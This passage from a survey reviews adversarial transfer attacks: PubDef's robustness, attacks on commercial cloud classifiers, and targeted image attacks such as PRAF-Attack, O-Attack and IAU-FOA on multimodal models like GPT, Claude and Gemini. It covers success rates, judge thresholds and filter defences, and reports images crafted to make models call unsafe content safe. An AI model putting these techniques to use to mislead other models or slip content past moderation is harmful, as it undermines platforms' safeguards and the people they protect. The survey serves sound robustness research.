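| CIFAR-10 | 96.3% | 85.3% | 96.1% | 68.8% | 88.6% |
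| CIFAR-100 | 81.5% | 68.8% | 76.2% | 32.8% | 50.8% |
| ImageNet | 80.4% | 63.0% | 78.6% | 36.2% | 63.0% |

The undefended networks had 0% accuracy under their worst attack. PubDef held up well against attacks using models and algorithms it had not trained on. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 90.3% under the worst attack used in training and 88.6% under the worst of all 264 attacks. On ImageNet, the figures were 70.6% and 63.0%. An attacker who could try several of the attacks on each image would succeed more often than these figures suggest.

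PubDef leaves out four kinds of attacker:

- **Attackers with the weights.** PGD with enough steps reduces PubDef's accuracy to 0%.
- **Attackers who send many queries.** After 1,000 queries per image with Square Attack, PubDef's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 8.8%, compared with 67.3% for the adversarially trained network. Adding random noise to every input raised PubDef's figure to 79.8%, but lowered its clean accuracy from 96.1% to 88.9%.
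- **Attackers who train their own substitute**, either on similar data or on labels from the target model. This excludes the pure and mixed attacks that Mahmood and colleagues studied.
- **Attackers who make other kinds of change**, such as rotations, which an $L_\infty$ budget doesn't describe.

Sitawarin and colleagues expect the operator to deal with the first two by keeping the weights secret and monitoring queries, but they acknowledge that a determined attacker could train a private substitute. This could greatly weaken a defence. ADP and k-Winners-Take-All, for example, were much easier to fool once the attacker trained a substitute on labels obtained by querying them.

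### Interpreting a low transfer rate

A transfer attack's success rate is only a lower bound on a model's vulnerability, because a failed attack doesn't rule out other adversarial examples within the perturbation budget. The rate can be low because few such examples exist or because the substitute's gradients don't lead to them. PubDef is an extreme example of the second case. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy is 88.6% under the strongest of 264 transfer attacks and 0% under a white-box attack.

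A low transfer success rate is still useful to an operator who can keep the weights secret and limit queries. It estimates how often an attacker with the same substitutes and budget would succeed, which may be the practical risk if the attacker can get nothing better. For a credible estimate, the tester needs both ordinary and robust substitutes, preferably trained in several ways, and substitutes trained on the target's own labels if attackers can obtain those labels.

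To learn about the model itself, the tester also needs a white-box attack and a gradient-free attack. If the white-box attack succeeds less often than the transfer attack, the model's gradients are probably masked and the white-box result overstates its robustness. If the white-box attack succeeds far more often, as with the robust Swin-L (26.0% white-box, 0.5% transfer), the low transfer rate is mostly due to a poor choice of substitute.

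## Do transfer attacks work on deployed commercial systems?

Companies that sell access to a model usually keep its weights secret, so outsiders can attack it only through queries and substitutes. Papernot and colleagues attacked classifiers hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google, using only the labels the classifiers returned. MetaMind's model misclassified 84.2% of their untargeted adversarial examples, Amazon's 96.2% and Google's 88.9%. For Amazon and Google, the substitute was a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, rather than a neural network.

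The researchers had created these models in their own accounts, so the attacks did no damage, and they reported the attacks to all three companies. Each company's service trained its model automatically and gave the researchers access only after training, so they couldn't have chosen a design that suited the attack. But these classifiers were trained for the study and were not products in public use. The MetaMind figure also comes from handwritten digits, with a large perturbation limit of 0.3.

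Liu and colleagues attacked Clarifai, a commercial service that labelled photographs, without knowing anything about its model or training data. Most of their untargeted examples fooled it. Clarifai also gave labels unrelated to the photograph for 57% of the targeted examples crafted on VGG-16 and 76% of those crafted on several networks. Because Clarifai used different labels from the ImageNet substitutes, the researchers counted how often it gave a label close in meaning to the target class, which it did for 18% of the examples crafted on several networks. This test is looser than the one they used on ImageNet networks, where the target class itself had to rank first.

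### Four cloud services in 2022

Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) examined this measurement problem in *Transfer Attacks Revisited* and ran a much larger test. They attacked the object recognition and face gender classification services of Alibaba, Baidu, Amazon and Google. They tried 180 combinations of substitute model, training data and attack algorithm, and evaluated 36,000 adversarial examples.

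These services return several labels at once, each with a confidence score, and choose them from a very large vocabulary. Amazon's service labelled a photograph of a baseball "Sports" (91.7%), "Sphere" (86.7%) and "Baseball" (78.9%). All three are correct, but scoring only the top label would count this as an error. For a handwritten zero, the service returned "Text", "Number" and "Symbol", but not the digit. Mao and colleagues therefore adapted the usual success measures to allow for multiple labels and mismatched vocabularies.

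They then compared their results with six findings from laboratory studies:

| Laboratory finding | Result on the cloud services |
|---|---|
| Single-step attacks transfer better than many-step ones | Held |
| Targeted attacks almost never transfer | Held in part: every kind of attack succeeded significantly more often than never |
| A larger $L_\infty$ budget greatly increases transfer | Held in part: the $L_2$ size of the change mattered far more |
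| Simpler substitutes work better | Did not hold: a medium depth could beat both shallower and deeper networks |
| VGG networks are the best substitutes | Did not hold: no architecture dominated |
| A larger logit margin on the substitute increases transfer | Did not hold in many cases: the gap in probability was a better guide |

The first and third findings are connected. As in the malware experiment, some of FGSM's advantage over many-step attacks may come from its larger $L_2$ changes. The study also left out momentum, Diverse Inputs and the other many-step methods developed to improve transfer.

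The cloud results don't refute the earlier claim about substitute complexity, because Demontis and colleagues measured complexity by how variable a substitute's loss is, while Mao and colleagues counted layers and parameters. The results on the logit margin and the probability gap also conflict less than they appear to, because the two measure nearly the same thing until the probability saturates. With two classes, a margin of 5 gives the leading class 99.3% of the probability, and a margin of 10 gives it 99.995%. Raising the margin further barely changes the gap, which fits the finding that very large margins often brought no benefit.

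The targeted result likewise needs caution, because the researchers used whatever wrong label the substitute gave an altered image as the target. An untargeted algorithm can usually reach that label much more easily than a distant class. Mao and colleagues also say that transfer attacks did poorly on average, although a well-chosen combination, such as one using FGSM for object recognition, gave stable success.

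### When the answer is a sentence

Recent attacks aim at multimodal language models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini. These models respond to images in words and have no fixed list of labels, so the attacker picks a target photograph instead of a target class. The attacker alters a source image until several open image encoders, used together as substitutes, represent it much as they represent the target photograph. The attack succeeds if the commercial model then describes the altered image as though it were the target.

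Someone has to decide whether two descriptions match, and researchers usually leave this to another language model. Write $D_T(x)$ for the target model's description of image $x$ and $s$ for the judge's similarity score, from 0 to 1. A targeted attack succeeds if

$$s\big(D_T(x'),\, D_T(x_{\text{tgt}})\big) > \theta,$$

where $x_{\text{tgt}}$ is the target photograph and $\theta$ is a threshold that the researchers choose.

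Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, show how much depends on $\theta$. This group is separate from the two other Wang groups whose 2026 papers came up earlier. Their method, PRAF-Attack, uses 1,000 source images from the 2017 competition, each paired with a random photograph from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday scenes. The budget is 16 on the 0-to-255 scale. They asked each model for a description of at most 20 words and counted a score above 0.5 as a success, then repeated the count at stricter thresholds:

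| Target model | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 81.4% | 73.7% | 54.3% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.8% | 40.8% | 31.8% | 17.7% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 81.3% | 58.1% | 49.0% | 29.9% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 70.2% | 50.5% | 41.3% | 25.5% | 7.9% |
| Claude 4.6 | 69.2% | 51.4% | 41.9% | 25.0% | 9.0% |
| Claude 4.7 | 76.5% | 60.0% | 49.6% | 30.7% | 9.5% |

With the same images and descriptions, the average falls from 75% at a threshold of 0.5 to 31% at 0.8 and 10% at 0.9. The threshold also changes how the models compare. GPT-4o looks about one and a half times as vulnerable as GPT-5.4 at 0.5, three times at 0.8 and seven times at 0.9. Gemini 2.5 moves from second most vulnerable at 0.5 to second least vulnerable at 0.9.

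The right threshold depends on what the attacker wants. The judge's instructions assign scores of 0.5 to 0.7 to descriptions with the same subject but a different perspective or missing details, and 0.8 to 0.9 to those with the same subject and "highly related descriptions". The lower range is enough for an attacker who wants a model to report a dog where there is none, but an attacker who wants it to report a particular scene needs the higher range.

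The strictest threshold may also count some complete successes as failures, because even two descriptions of the same photograph by the same model may not score above 0.9. Having each model describe the unaltered target twice would show the highest success rate possible.

Even at a lenient threshold, it is unlikely that many pairs passed by chance. An older attack called COA, run on the same pairs, had a success rate of 0.0% on all six models at a threshold of 0.5. Its altered images evidently contained almost nothing of the target, so they serve as a rough control for how often unrelated pictures pass.

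### Newer models in September and October 2026

Two later papers used nearly the same test. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced O-Attack, which uses the last several layers of each substitute instead of only the final one, along with captions of the two pictures. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) introduced IAU-FOA, which matches parts of the two pictures as well as the whole and varies brightness and colour during the attack.

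| | O-Attack | IAU-FOA, main test | IAU-FOA, newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | September 2026 | October 2026 | October 2026 |
| Commercial models | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Pairs per model | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Budget (0-to-255 scale) | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Judge | A language model | GPT-4o | GPT-4o |
| Score needed | Above 0.5 | At least 0.5 | At least 0.5 |
| Average success | 77.1% | 75.0% | 66.7% |
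| Range across models | 62.3–85.7% | 67.2–82.2% | 55.7–81.2% |

Jia and colleagues ran the test on the newer models in August 2026. IAU-FOA succeeded on 55.7% of pairs with GPT-5.6 Luna, 59.6% with GPT-5.6 Terra, 61.4% with GPT-5.6 Sol, 75.6% with Claude Opus 5 and 81.2% with Gemini 3.7 Flash. The strongest earlier attack they tested, MPCAttack, averaged 45.2% on the same five models.

The averages don't establish which of the new attacks is best, because the papers disagree about attacks that all three tested:

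| Attack and target model | Wang and colleagues | Nie and colleagues | Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPCAttack on GPT-5.4 | 38.3% | 43.5% | 39.0% |
| MPCAttack on Claude 4.6 | 67.1% | 76.7% | 62.1% |
| MPCAttack on Gemini 3.1 | 62.5% | 77.6% | 67.5% |
| M-Attack-v2 on GPT-5.4 | 36.9% | 46.5% | 38.3% |
| M-Attack-v2 on Claude 4.6 | 64.5% | 76.4% | 63.0% |
| M-Attack-v2 on Gemini 3.1 | 43.8% | 66.7% | 50.6% |

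Nie and colleagues report the highest rate in every row, by up to 23 points. Each team drew its own random target photographs, and the prompts, judges, substitutes and exact model versions may also have differed. O-Attack's higher rate on GPT-5.4 (77.2%, compared with 67.2% for IAU-FOA) may therefore be partly due to an easier test.

The choice of pairs can make a large difference. Jia and colleagues also ran smaller tests with 100 pairs, on which IAU-FOA averaged 85.5% over the six main models instead of 75.0%. The two older attacks also did about 10 points better on the 100 pairs, which suggests that IAU-FOA's higher rate came from easier pairs rather than overfitting, even though Jia and colleagues had used tests of this size to choose its settings.

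### Why these rates don't compare with ImageNet rates

In the February 2026 benchmark, L2T produced the target class 77.6% of the time on seven ImageNet networks. O-Attack's average on ten commercial models is 77.1%. Both attacks took 300 steps with a budget of 16, but the two percentages count different things, so their similarity doesn't show that a commercial model is as easy to steer as an ImageNet classifier.

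A targeted ImageNet attack fails if the target is one breed of terrier and the network predicts another. A judge that accepts the same subject with missing details would probably accept "a small dog on a lawn" for either breed. In other respects, a target sentence is harder to match than a class label because the output has to convey the main subject of a whole scene. There is no way to convert between the two scales. The commercial success rates would be far lower at a threshold of 0.8 or 0.9.

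The substitutes also differ. The benchmark used a single ResNet-50, while the three attacks on commercial models use three to five image encoders, including three versions of CLIP. Jia and colleagues note that many multimodal models are built on encoders like CLIP. A commercial model's image encoder might therefore closely resemble one of the substitutes, but outsiders can't check.

### Other tasks

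Nie and colleagues asked six commercial models ordinary questions about the source images. The models' answers exactly matched the reference answer 50.3% of the time on clean images and 12.1% after the attack. This measure counts any wrong answer, whether or not the attacker chose it, so it is closer to an untargeted test.

They also asked two models whether images contained unsafe content, such as violence. The attack reduced the share of unsafe images flagged from 76.3% to 9.1% for GPT-5.5 and from 65.7% to 1.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. The attacker only needs the model to answer "safe", so a vague or partly mistaken description of the image is enough. The test covers a general model working alone. A platform that also checks the uploader's history or compares uploads with known images would have other chances to catch unsafe images.

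More reasoning did not reliably protect GPT-5.5 from O-Attack, which succeeded 64% of the time when the model answered without reasoning and 70% with high reasoning effort. The whole-number percentages suggest a test of about 100 pairs, so the six-point difference could easily be chance and is weak evidence that reasoning makes the attack stronger.

### Compression, resizing and filters

A test through a company's programming interface includes whatever resizing the company applies, even though the researchers can't see it. It doesn't include what happens to a picture on the way there. A messaging app may compress it, a website may shrink it, and a cautious operator may filter it. Jia and colleagues applied six treatments to the altered images and measured IAU-FOA's average success on the six main commercial models, using 100 pairs:

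| Treatment | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 85.5% |
| JPEG compression at quality 75 | 80.3% |
| Colour depth reduced to 4 bits | 77.8% |
| Smoothing by total-variation minimisation | 73.7% |
| ComDefend (compression and rebuilding by neural networks) | 61.8% |
| Median filter over 3-by-3 blocks | 60.5% |
| DISCO (a learned purifier) | 58.7% |

Ordinary compression hardly weakens the attack. A median filter works nearly as well as the best learned purifier, but the attack still succeeds more than half the time. These figures don't include each filter's effect on ordinary pictures, where a median filter can blur small print.

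Wang and colleagues found larger effects on four open models. JPEG compression reduced PRAF-Attack's average success from 88.6% to 70.1%, and DiffPure, the diffusion purifier, reduced it to 42.7%. Neither study used images crafted to survive a particular filter. In the tests on ordinary classifiers, examples crafted through one purifier often got past others, so an attacker who expected filtering could probably recover some of the lost success.

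The effect of resizing is harder to judge from these papers. Jia and colleagues shrank every source image to 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for the substitutes, before attacking it. People usually upload much larger photographs. A service that shrinks them averages or discards neighbouring pixels, which may remove part of a fine-grained perturbation. An attacker can avoid this by submitting a small picture, unless the service or task requires a large one.

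### Changing models and the attacker's costs

An attack's success rate on a commercial model applies to one version at one time, and it predicts the rate on the next version poorly. PRAF-Attack succeeded much less often on GPT-5.4 than on GPT-4o, but more often on Claude 4.7 than on Claude 4.6. With IAU-FOA, success fell from 82.2% on Claude Opus 4.8 to 75.6% on Claude Opus 5, but rose from 77.6% on Gemini 3.5 Flash to 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash. Updates therefore don't reliably make a model harder to attack.

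The attacks take a fair amount of computation. PRAF-Attack needs about 109 seconds per image on a data-centre graphics processor. O-Attack needs about 245 seconds on a high-end consumer card, or nearly three days for 1,000 images. This would hardly deter someone who wants to get a single picture past a filter, but it would slow down anyone who wanted to alter millions of pictures. Generators are much faster, but AnyAttack, the one in these comparisons, succeeded on at most 1% of pairs against the commercial models in Wang and colleagues' test.

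Crafting an image takes no queries to the target model, but developing the attack did. To choose just one of IAU-FOA's settings, Jia and colleagues tested six values on six commercial models with 100 pairs each, which required 3,600 descriptions of altered images. A company that watches for unusual traffic might notice that many queries, but a later attacker who reuses the published settings and submits one image would give it much less to notice.

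A person may notice a large change to the input, but O-Attack succeeded less often when the change was smaller. Its average success rate on six commercial models was 81.4% at a perturbation budget of 16, 67.3% at 12 and 47.7% at 8. The drop varied by model. At a budget of 8, the attack still succeeded 52% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 57% on Grok 4.3, but its success rate on Kimi K2.5 fell from 79.7% at 16 to 25% at 8.
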